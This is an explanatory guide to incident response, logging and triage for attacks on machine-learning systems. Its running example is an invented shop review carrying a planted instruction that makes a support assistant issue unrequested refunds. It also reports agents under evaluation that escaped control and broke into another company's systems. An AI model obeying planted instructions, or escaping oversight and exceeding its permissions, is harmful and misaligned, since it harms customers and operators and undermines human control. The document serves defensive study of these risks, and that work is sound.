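# Responding to attacks on machine-learning systems: incident logging, severity ratings and human review of automated responses

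## What counts as a security incident in a machine-learning system

A security incident is an event that harms a computer system or its data, or is about to. Incident response is the work that follows: noticing the event, stopping it, repairing the damage and telling the people who need to know. Organisations have done this work for decades, mostly against stolen passwords, malicious software and network break-ins. Many now also run machine-learning systems, programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include fraud detectors, image classifiers and assistants based on large language models. Attackers target these systems too, and some of their methods have no close counterpart in attacks on older software.

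In a large organisation, the people who first see an attack usually work in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts, investigates them and starts the response. They may be employed by an outside firm, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this guide, incident handlers confirm that an incident has happened, gather and analyse evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, look for the root cause and restore the service. Senior managers may keep for themselves the decisions that hurt the business most, such as shutting down a critical service.

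### Events, alerts, incidents and near misses

An invented example helps explain the terms. An online shop runs a support assistant based on a large language model. When a customer asks about a product, the shop's software retrieves reviews of it and passes them to the model with the question. The assistant can also issue refunds through the shop's payment system. An attacker posts a review of a kettle. Two lines praise the kettle, and the rest tells the assistant to refund, in full, the latest order of whichever customer is asking.

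Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt, a software update or an application answering a transaction request. Posting the kettle review is an event, and so is every refund. An alert is an event that someone or something has flagged as suspicious. A rule at the shop might flag any refund on an order nobody complained about. Such an alert can be a false positive, triggered by harmless activity, if an employee had promised the customer a refund by telephone.

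Deciding whether the alert points to an incident takes judgement. The guide takes its definition of an incident from US federal law. The definition covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules. The shop has an incident once an analyst has traced a refund back to the planted review.

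A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone does. The shop's vulnerability is that its model may act on instructions it finds in a review, and this has been true since the day the assistant went live. A near miss is an occurrence that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the assistant might request the refund, but the payment system happens to reject it because the order is too old. The shop loses no money, but it learns the same thing about its assistant as it would have if the refund had gone through. The line between a near miss and an incident is not sharp, because the legal definition of an incident includes imminent jeopardy. A planted review that no customer's question has yet brought up could count as either.

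### The response cycle

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3, published in April 2025, replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, plus a category for improvement that draws on all six.

| Function | The work it covers | In the invented shop |
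|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting strategy, policy and authority | Deciding who may switch the assistant off |
| Identify | Knowing the assets and their risks | Listing the model, its instructions, its data sources and its tools |
| Protect | Putting safeguards in place | Restricting which refunds the payment system will accept |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Flagging refunds that no customer requested |
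| Respond | Acting on a detected incident | Removing the review and suspending refunds |
| Recover | Restoring assets and operations | Correcting the wrong refunds, testing the assistant, switching refunds back on |
| Improve | Turning lessons into changes | Adding the planted text to the assistant's tests |

Governing, identifying and protecting go on all the time and serve many purposes besides incident response. Detecting, responding and recovering make up the response itself. Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the incidents themselves. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to draw its lessons waits too long. If a second review with the same wording appears on the first afternoon, the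 shop should change its detection rule that afternoon.

The functions apply fairly easily to machine learning. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, goes through them one by one in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Governing, for instance, includes deciding who may put new model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, into service. Identifying includes keeping an inventory of datasets and prompts. Recovery may mean retraining a model from a trusted earlier state, which is a much bigger job than reinstalling a program.

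### The main attacks

NIST also catalogues attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts them by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered images that made vision systems classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

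Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker contaminates the model's training data and the model learns behaviour the attacker chose. CoSAI gives the example of fake reviews that lead a model to favour certain products. In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, such as a secret phrase.

The kettle review looks like that example of poisoning but works differently. The shop's model reads the review while answering a question, and no training takes place, so deleting the review should stop it from influencing new conversations. The term "poisoning" is used loosely, though, and CoSAI also applies it to tampering with the documents that a system retrieves, which it calls "knowledge base poisoning". If the shop later trained a model on its chat records, the planted text could still end up in the training data.

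Model theft means copying a proprietary model. The attacker may steal the weights file, or may send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. The second method produces heavy traffic but leaves no trace of a break-in.

Other attacks extract private data. A model can retain traces of its training records. An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, or model inversion to reconstruct sensitive details, such as a medical history, from the model's outputs.

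Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, for example to make an assistant disclose restricted information. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, email, product review or other material, and the model reads it while answering an innocent user's question. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect injection under violations of availability, integrity and privacy, so a responder can infer very little about the damage from the name of the technique.

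The last kind of attack is misuse of an agent's tools. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by searching a database, sending a message or paying a refund. An attacker who influences the model's text gains some of those powers, and may combine several harmless-looking tools to do something that none of them allows alone. In the shop, tool misuse follows injection within seconds, and the money goes out through a payment system that nobody has hacked. NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of its catalogue on 9 November that centres on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December.

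### What changes from ordinary software

Language models disrupt nearly every step of the conventional response to a security incident. In that routine, as Microsoft's security blog describes it, responders replay what happened, trace it through the code, find and patch the defect, and confirm that the same input no longer causes the fault.

First, the attack may be written in plain language. A scanner for malicious code would find nothing in the kettle review, which contains no attachment, link or malformed data, and a human moderator might take it for a joke. The review is an attack because of its meaning and because a model with access to refunds will read it.

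Replaying a conversation may not reproduce the failure. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, and CoSAI warns that it will not in general give exactly the same output twice, even with the same input and the same operator's instructions. Suppose the planted review works on the shop's assistant one time in twenty. An analyst who replays the conversation ten times will see ten harmless answers about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and may wrongly close the case. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the analyst needs 59 replays, assuming each is independent. The same calculation applies after a repair, so a few clean tests are weak evidence that the repair worked. This is why Microsoft recommends sustained monitoring after a fix instead of a single test pass, and why responders depend so heavily on having logged the original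 output.

Finally, there may be no faulty line of code. Microsoft describes the root cause of a bad output as a probability distribution shaped by training data, the text in the model's context and users' inputs. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. A filter or further training can make the failure rarer, but neither fixes it permanently the way a patch can fix a software flaw. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

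Most of a machine-learning system is ordinary software, and some of its failures are ordinary too. For example, the shop's payment system accepted a refund on an order that the customer had never complained about, and a programmer can fix that and test the fix in the usual way. Microsoft holds that the older principles of incident response still apply: one person is clearly in command, the team stops the harm before it finishes investigating, and nobody is penalized for raising an alarm too early. These principles are more pressing for machine-learning systems because a faulty safeguard can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees one.

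### How far the word "incident" should reach

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and NIST has since adopted its definition of an incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents an AI cybersecurity incident under this definition as an occurrence that unlawfully damages, or is about to damage, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on either. Confidentiality means only the right people can see the data, integrity means nobody has improperly altered the data or the workings of the system, and availability means the service is there when people need it. The kettle review violates integrity. Including other systems in the definition also matters, because the shop's loss shows up in the payment records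 and not in the model.

CISA's playbook excludes safety and fairness. If a bank's model turns down women more often than equally qualified men, that is a serious problem, but under CISA's definition it is a cybersecurity incident only if somebody tampered with the model. CoSAI counts much more as an AI incident, including model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data), algorithmic bias and decisions that nobody can explain. One of its examples is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks".

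The case for the narrow definition is largely practical. A SOC has powers that work against an adversary: it can block an account, revoke a key, isolate a machine. None of these helps with a biased lending model, whose repair calls for statisticians and lawyers and may take months. The narrow definition also stays close to the one in NIST's general guide, so that existing plans and training still apply. (The laws that oblige organisations to report incidents have definitions of their own.)

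Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95 per cent involved no attacker. This is good evidence that organisations should plan for failures without an attacker, since one that prepared only for attacks would have been unprepared for nearly all of these incidents. But the eight or nine attacks on the list are poor evidence that attacks are rare, because the list includes only cases that reached the media. A discriminatory decision has victims who complain, whereas the owner of a stolen model may never notice the theft. The list also ends before assistants with access to payments or email came into wide use.

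A better argument for the wide scope is that responders usually know little in the first hour. CoSAI lists both data poisoning and innocent drift as possible causes of a shift in a model's inputs or outputs, so someone has to investigate to find out whether an attacker was involved. Microsoft adds that if a classification scheme has no category for the newer harms, they will end up in "other", where their pattern disappears. These points seem right, but they support a wide intake rather than a wide definition. A SOC can accept every report of strange behaviour, look for an attacker, and pass the case to the team that owns the model if it finds none.

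NIST appears to be moving toward a similar division. Raunak and Cihon propose separate guidance for two categories: "AI under attack", where the AI system is the object, and "misuse or malfunction", where it is the subject. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, similarly distinguishes incidents in which AI is the victim, which fit CISA's definition, from those in which AI is used to deceive, for instance by writing better phishing emails, which do not. The guidance is still to come, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

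Agents make this division harder to maintain. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or safeguards. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its control and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved. The agents had found and shared a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw not yet known to the software's makers.

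The kettle case, by contrast, is an attack, however oddly the shop's assistant behaved. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed actions, because an adversary directed them, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident.

### How often organisations meet such attacks

There are few good counts of security incidents in machine-learning systems. In an early questionnaire study, published in 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 industry practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and the ones they worried about. Few companies had connected a language model to their payments or email at the time, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

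Cross reports an October 2026 survey finding that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. The security company IRONSCALES surveyed 501 IT and cybersecurity professionals in the United States. The finding calls for some caution because IRONSCALES sells security products and because an incident "involving" an agent need not be an attack on it. An agent that exposed a file by mistake may well count. The survey suggests that such incidents are not unusual among companies that use agents, but the finding doesn't show how many each enterprise had or how severe they were, so a SOC could not use it to plan staffing.

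Preparation seems to lag behind. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and cyber matters, observes that not many organisations have updated their response playbooks for AI incidents, though this is a practitioner's impression and not a measurement. Surveys may also undercount attacks, because organisations cannot report attacks they had no means of detecting. According to Microsoft, many organisations do not yet monitor their AI systems for the relevant signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or on social media.

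## What to log so that an attack can be reconstructed

When a customer is the first to notice an attack, the SOC has to reconstruct it from records made before anyone suspected anything. In the invented shop, the first sign might be a customer asking why the shop has refunded a toaster that works. The payment record gives the amount and the time. To trace the refund to a review of a kettle, an analyst also needs to know what the customer asked, which reviews the software retrieved, what text reached the model and what the model did with it. An ordinary web server log would show little more than that the customer's browser contacted the support page.

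### The fields of a single request

CoSAI lists twelve attributes of model activity that it considers essential for detecting and investigating attacks. The table gives, for each one, a question that an investigator could not answer without it. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write.)

| Field | Question that would go unanswered |
|---|---|
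| Time | Did the review appear before the first unexplained refund? |
| Identity | Which customer was asking, and under which account did the software act? |
| Prompt | What text did the model receive? |
| Output | What did the model write, and did it disclose anything private? |
| Model name and version | Which model answered, and had anyone approved it for use? |
| Token use | Did someone send unusually long or numerous requests, perhaps to copy the model or exhaust the service? |
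| Latency | When did the service start to slow down, and on which requests? |
| Retrieved documents | Which reviews did the model read before it answered? |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant do besides write, and with what arguments? |
| Confidence | How sure was a classifier of a decision that turned out to be wrong? |
| Drift measures | When did inputs or outputs begin to depart from their usual pattern? |
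| Trace or session ID | Which entries in other systems belong to this conversation? |

The prompt is the easiest of these to get wrong. CoSAI uses the term to mean the raw input sent to the model, which in the shop consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved reviews and the customer's question. A developer who logs only what the customer typed will record a harmless question about a kettle but not the attack.

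The log also needs more than one entry to identify who was behind a refund, because the assistant issues every refund under its own account and the payment system's log would show the same name each time. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises also recording the user's role and login method, and the network address or device where possible. For tool calls, it advises recording the parameters, the target system, whether a person approved the call, whether it succeeded and how much data came back. Recording whether a call succeeded matters for near misses, because a failed call may be the only sign that the assistant tried to issue a refund.

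Timestamps from different servers show the order of events only if the servers' clocks agree. If a payment server's clock runs forty seconds slow, the logs can show a refund going out before the customer asked for it.

Confidence scores and drift measurements help less in a case like this one. CoSAI notes that a very low confidence score can point to an attacker's influence, and that an unusually high score on a manipulated input can point to evasion. A score at either extreme therefore proves little until an analyst compares it with scores on ordinary inputs. That comparison is useful for a fraud detector, but many language-model services return no single score for an answer, so the shop would leave the field empty. Drift has to be calculated over thousands of requests, so the shop would store it once a day and link each request to that day's figure.

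### Versions, training data and memory

Even complete request records don't show how the system was set up at the time. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging changes to the model, its safeguards, its permissions and its connections to other software. Suppose the unexplained refunds began on 3 November, the day after the shop raised the assistant's refund limit from £20 to £100. The review may have been online for months, with the payment system rejecting most of the refunds it prompted for exceeding the old limit. An analyst who didn't know about the new limit would look for an attacker who arrived on 3 November.

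The shop should also keep every version of the system prompt, with its date and author, and put the version number in each request record. Otherwise nobody can later establish what instructions the assistant had when it paid the refund.

Training data may be poisoned months before the model produces its first bad output. For each training run, an organisation therefore needs a record of which version of the dataset it used, where each part came from, when it was collected and which model the run produced. CoSAI adds that investigators should be able to trace whether users' inputs entered later training sets. If the shop trains on its chat records, it can use this history to identify the models trained on the planted text. Without it, the shop would have to suspect every model trained since the review appeared.

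Some assistants also keep a memory, in the form of notes that they save in one conversation and read in another. An attacker who gets a false note saved can influence conversations long after the original text has gone. The shop would need to log each note as the assistant saves it, with the time and the conversation that produced it. It would also need dated copies of the memory and of the review store, including the search index that decides which reviews the model sees. (Responders should copy the current state before they begin containment.)

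### Why a replay cannot replace the original output

CoSAI considers it essential to keep the raw output, because running the conversation again may produce a different one. By then, the attacker may have edited the review, the search index may return a different review, or the supplier may have put a new version of the model behind the same name. Random word choice can also change the output. Logging the model's settings helps, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, and at zero most of this variation disappears. Even then, small numerical differences between servers can change a word, and every later word depends on the earlier ones.

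A replay that triggers a refund shows that the review can cause one, but the original record is needed to establish whether it caused the refund in question. A replay that triggers no refund is even less conclusive, because the review does not work every time.

The shop should log the model's raw output, before any filtering or formatting. Its software removes the model's refund request from the text and passes it to the payment system, so the customer sees only a sentence about a kettle. A log of the displayed text would omit the request that triggered the refund.

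### From the refund back to the review

Here is one record from the shop, written in JSON, a common text format for named values. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash.

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T14:22:07.418Z",
  "trace_id": "7f3a91",
  "session_id": "s-20418",
  "identity": {"customer": "c-5530", "acting_account": "support-assistant"},
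  "model": "assistant-model, version 4.1",
  "settings": {"system_prompt": "v37", "configuration": "v112", "temperature": 0.7},
  "customer_text": "Does the K200 kettle switch itself off?",
  "retrieved_docs": [
    {"id": "review-8812", "version": 1, "hash": "b41c09..."},
    {"id": "review-9147", "version": 1, "hash": "e07d52..."}
  ],
  "full_prompt_hash": "93fa1e...",
  "raw_output": "Yes, it switches off when the water boils. [refund request: order o-77120, full amount]",
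  "displayed_text": "Yes, it switches off when the water boils.",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "o-77120", "amount": "GBP 64.00",
     "approved_by": null, "status": "success", "payment_id": "p-30918"}
  ],
  "token_usage": {"input": 2140, "output": 38},
  "latency_ms": 1890,
  "confidence_score": null,
  "drift_record": "2026-11-03"
}
```

The analyst starts from payment p-30918, the refund for the toaster. The payment system stored the request's trace ID, 7f3a91, and searching for it brings up this record. Without a shared ID, the analyst would have to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable on a busy day. The customer asked whether a kettle switches itself off and did not mention a refund. The approval field is empty, so no employee approved the refund.

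That leaves the two reviews. Review 9147 now contains only two lines of praise on the website, because the attacker has since edited it. According to the record, the model read version 1, which the shop's review store still holds. The hash of the stored version matches the one in the record, so the analyst can be confident that the text is the same. Below the praise, version 1 contains an instruction for the assistant to refund the latest order of whoever is asking. The analyst can then rebuild the whole prompt from its parts and compare its hash with the recorded one, to make sure that the prompt contained nothing else.

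The analyst next searches for every conversation in which the model read version 1 of the review. Suppose there are 220, and 11 of them contain a refund that nobody requested. Those 11 refunds are the known damage. If the shop finds no such refunds in conversations that did not include the review, that is strong evidence that the review caused them, though no log can prove why a model produced a particular output. The review store also records which account posted the text, so the analyst can look for that account's other reviews.

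If the record had not listed the retrieved documents, the analyst would have seen only an innocent question and an unexplained refund. The obvious explanations would have been a stolen customer account or a fault in the payment software.

### What projects log in practice

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub. They chose projects that used at least one of 20 software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability or security, and excluded tutorials and student exercises. They extracted 2,937 logging statements, the instructions that make a program write to its log. Two researchers classified a sample of 340.

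The researchers found no metric in 249 of these (73.2 per cent), which mostly contained general debugging messages. Another 48 recorded hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. Performance figures such as accuracy were recorded in 17 and model weights in 15, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 11. They also wrote to 2,735 contributors to the projects, of whom 22 replied. One said the aim was to capture only system events and data flow, to fix performance problems and check for possible data leaks.

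Developers who log anything specific to machine learning mostly log what they need to repeat or evaluate a training run. A responder could use those logs to see how the model was trained, which would help with poisoned training data but not with the shop's trouble, which began long after training.

The study is only indirect evidence about attacks. Foalem and colleagues looked for metrics of fairness, privacy and explainability, so a logging statement they classed as "no metric" might still record a user's request or a failed login. They read source code rather than the logs of running services, which separate software often records. The developers of these projects had also shown some interest in responsible AI, so the average project may log less. The survey had a response rate of 0.8 per cent, so its results are illustrative only.

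### Two gaps in Microsoft's audit logs

A product's audit log can be incomplete. The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's files, should show each file that Copilot opens for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not show that Copilot had read the file. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry.

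An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, as it did when Korman was testing a product that relied on the log. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. According to Pistachio, Microsoft also said it had no plans to inform customers, so their older logs may have gaps they do not know about. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

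This account comes mainly from one company, but Microsoft rated the flaw and fixed it, which supports the central finding. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, notes that no specific harm was reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because the gap was in the log that an organisation would have checked for harm.

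Pistachio does not explain the cause. The pattern suggests that the log entry depended on the link in Copilot's answer, which a user's request could change. It is safer for each component to log its own actions. In the shop, the search software should log the reviews it retrieves and the payment system should log the refunds it pays, so that no text given to the model can alter either record.

The second gap concerned changes to the set-up. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at Datadog Security Labs created an agent in Microsoft's agent-building tool, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. They found no entries for changing the agent's authentication, changing its conversation logging, sharing it or publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off the conversation log, published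 the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, but when Datadog Security Labs repeated the test in November, two of the four kinds of entry were missing again. In March 2026 Datadog still could not get them consistently, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, so it has an interest in the subject, but any customer can use the same method. The shop could make one harmless refund and one settings change each week, then check that both appear in the log. It should keep doing this after a repair, since the fault in Microsoft's logging came back.

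### Full text, hashes and secrets

Customers tell a support assistant their addresses, their illnesses and sometimes their passwords. A complete log collects all of this in one place, which makes the log itself a target. If full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash together with the time, the user and the model.

A hash can confirm that a text the shop already has is the one the model read, but it cannot be used to recover a lost text. Hashing therefore suits reviews, which the shop stores anyway, but works badly for customers' questions, because the log may hold the only copy and a direct prompt injection places the attack in the question. Hashing also does not make personal data anonymous. A six-digit order number has only a million possible values, so anyone with the log could hash them all and look for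 a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Redacted text is usually the better compromise for questions, but a filter that deletes long strings because they resemble passwords may also delete an instruction that an attacker has encoded. The shop could keep the unredacted text for a short time in a separate encrypted store.

Redaction often fails because of ordinary coding mistakes. In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 101 security problems from the logging code of 63 open-source projects. In 43 of them, the largest group, the code did not mask sensitive data or masked it badly. In another 38, the code wrote sensitive data to the log, including passwords, keys or other credentials in 20 cases. Apache Hive, a database system, removed confidential details from queries only after logging them. Apache Kafka,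 which passes messages between programs, masked passwords according to the names of their settings, so a password under a misspelled name stayed readable.

These counts cover problems that developers had noticed and mostly fixed, so they do not show how common each kind is in running services, but they can still help the shop decide what to test. The shop should redact data before anything is written to disk, and test the redaction on sentences as well as labelled fields, because a customer may type a card number in the middle of a complaint.

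### Protecting the log

Attackers can also write to a log through the text it stores. Yuan and colleagues describe a fault in Apache Karaf, a platform for running Java applications, that let an attacker insert line breaks into a message and forge entries. Only 2 of their 101 cases carried this risk, but an assistant's log consists largely of text from strangers. The sample record stores each text as a value inside quotation marks. Correctly written JSON encodes any line break in that value, so a forged entry would remain visibly part of the review.

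The log also contains the planted instruction, which could influence a language model if an analyst asks it to summarise the evidence. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools and recommends running them in an isolated environment. The shop's analysts should not give the log to an assistant that can issue refunds.

To protect old entries, the shop can send its logs to a separate system where the assistant's account can add records but not change or delete them. It can also chain the records by computing each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash. Anyone who alters record 500 must then recalculate every hash from 500 onwards to hide the change. An intruder who controls the whole log could do this, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot reach. A chain reveals tampering with existing entries, but it would not have revealed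 the gaps in Microsoft's logs, because the system never made those entries.

The log also needs access controls. Most investigations can begin with times, IDs and tool calls, which many analysts can be allowed to see. The shop could open the full text only for a numbered case and record who reads it.

### Storage and retention

Storage is often a smaller obstacle than it seems. A service that logs a million requests a day at 20 KB each writes 20 GB a day, or 3.6 TB in 180 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Backups and search indexes multiply that figure, and agents can raise it much further. If an agent reads long documents and each request takes 2 MB to log, the total at the same request rate is 360 TB in 180 days.

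Much of this data is repeated, because the same system prompt and popular reviews appear in many records. If the repeated text makes up 15 KB of each 20 KB record, the service can store each version once, refer to it by number and hash, and reduce the total from 3.6 TB to about 0.9 TB. Alternatively, it could keep the full 20 KB for 30 days and then only 1 KB of times, IDs and tool calls. This would take 0.75 TB over 180 days, but if an attack were discovered in the third month after it happened, the text would already have been deleted.

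CoSAI recommends setting log-retention goals when designing the system, then replacing older logs with newer ones (rotation) to stay within its limits. The right retention period depends on how long attacks go unnoticed. A customer may report an unexpected refund within days, but a hidden backdoor can stay inactive for a year before it is triggered. But data-protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. One workable arrangement is to give every record a fixed deletion date but let investigators keep the records of an open case.

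### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a model the shop used to screen job applicants probably would.

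Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider, which develops or markets the system, and by the deployer, which uses it. The Article sets minimum log contents only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, goes further than the Article by presenting much the same list as a minimum for high-risk systems in general.

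Article 12 does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or tool calls. An organisation could therefore log everything on the minimum list and still be unable to trace a prompt injection.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP notes that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so deleting logs after 180 days would break the rule.

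None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the three Articles without changing their content. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027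 to specify which.

### Shared formats

The Act does not specify a format for the log, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, addresses the subject most directly.

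Two open projects address related parts of the problem. OpenTelemetry defines how programs record and pass on traces, which would help the shop carry trace 7f3a91 from the assistant to the payment system. It has also worked on common names for the details of model calls. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events a common structure, so that a SOC can search alerts from different products together. This would help the shop's analysts compare the refund with a suspicious login. Neither project can supply a field that the shop never recorded, but the shop can safely start with its own field names if it documents them, because translating names later is easy.

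## Deciding whether an alert is an incident and what kind it is

Complete records let an analyst trace a refund back to a review, but someone first has to decide whether the refund is worth investigating. During triage, the analyst checks whether an alert is real. If it is, the analyst finds the affected components, categorizes the attack, opens an incident record and names an owner.

CoSAI identifies the category of incident before the components involved. Starting with the components suits the shop better, because an unexplained refund looks the same whether it came from a stolen account, a payment fault or a planted review. If a review caused it, the analyst cannot name the attack before finding that review.

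### Where signals come from

For automatic detection, CoSAI recommends language-model classifiers that flag suspicious conversations, software that checks new text for similarity in meaning to known attacks, and alarms on unusual token use. It also recommends that people check a sample of high-risk operations, which in the shop would be refunds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI providers arrange such checks in layers. A fast filter screens each request and answer, a slower classifier re-examines whatever the filter flagged, and a periodic review of stored logs looks for patterns that neither can detect in a single conversation.

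Every source also produces signals with a harmless explanation, which the analyst has to rule out.

| Source | Possible signal in the shop | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A review contains an instruction to the assistant | The reviewer is quoting a scam email |
| Usage anomaly | Refunds triple in an hour | The shop has recalled a faulty toaster |
| User complaint | A customer asks about a refund for goods that work | An employee promised it by telephone |
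| Outside researcher | An email describes how a review can steer the assistant | The method worked only on an older version |
| Vendor | The model's supplier reports abnormal traffic from the shop's account | The shop was running a load test |

Customer complaints would be unlikely to reveal the problem with the kettle review, because a customer who unexpectedly receives £64 has little reason to complain. An outside researcher might find the weakness sooner but needs somewhere to report it. NIST's incident response guide tells organisations to set up a channel for third-party reports and to take them seriously, including claims that the organisation's systems are attacking someone else.

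### How often people notice first

The best figures on who notices incidents come from Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They studied resolved or mitigated incidents recorded in Microsoft's internal database from June 2020 to February 2024. They identified generative-AI incidents by the service named in the record, or by words such as "GPT" and "LLM" in the title. They then compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents (the exact number is secret under company policy) with an equal number from other cloud services.

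People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of those in other services. Monitoring software detected the rest. Part of the explanation is that 45.9 per cent of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users were often the ones to report bad answers.

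To study symptoms and causes, two of the researchers hand-labelled a smaller set of high-severity incidents with detailed root causes. They agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 to 0.93). About half of these incidents were slow or failing services, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments and 14.5 per cent were invalid outputs. The causes were infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, customers' mistakes and operators' errors. Neither the symptoms nor the causes include a category for attacks, although one case involved a malicious user who got round a limit on batch size.

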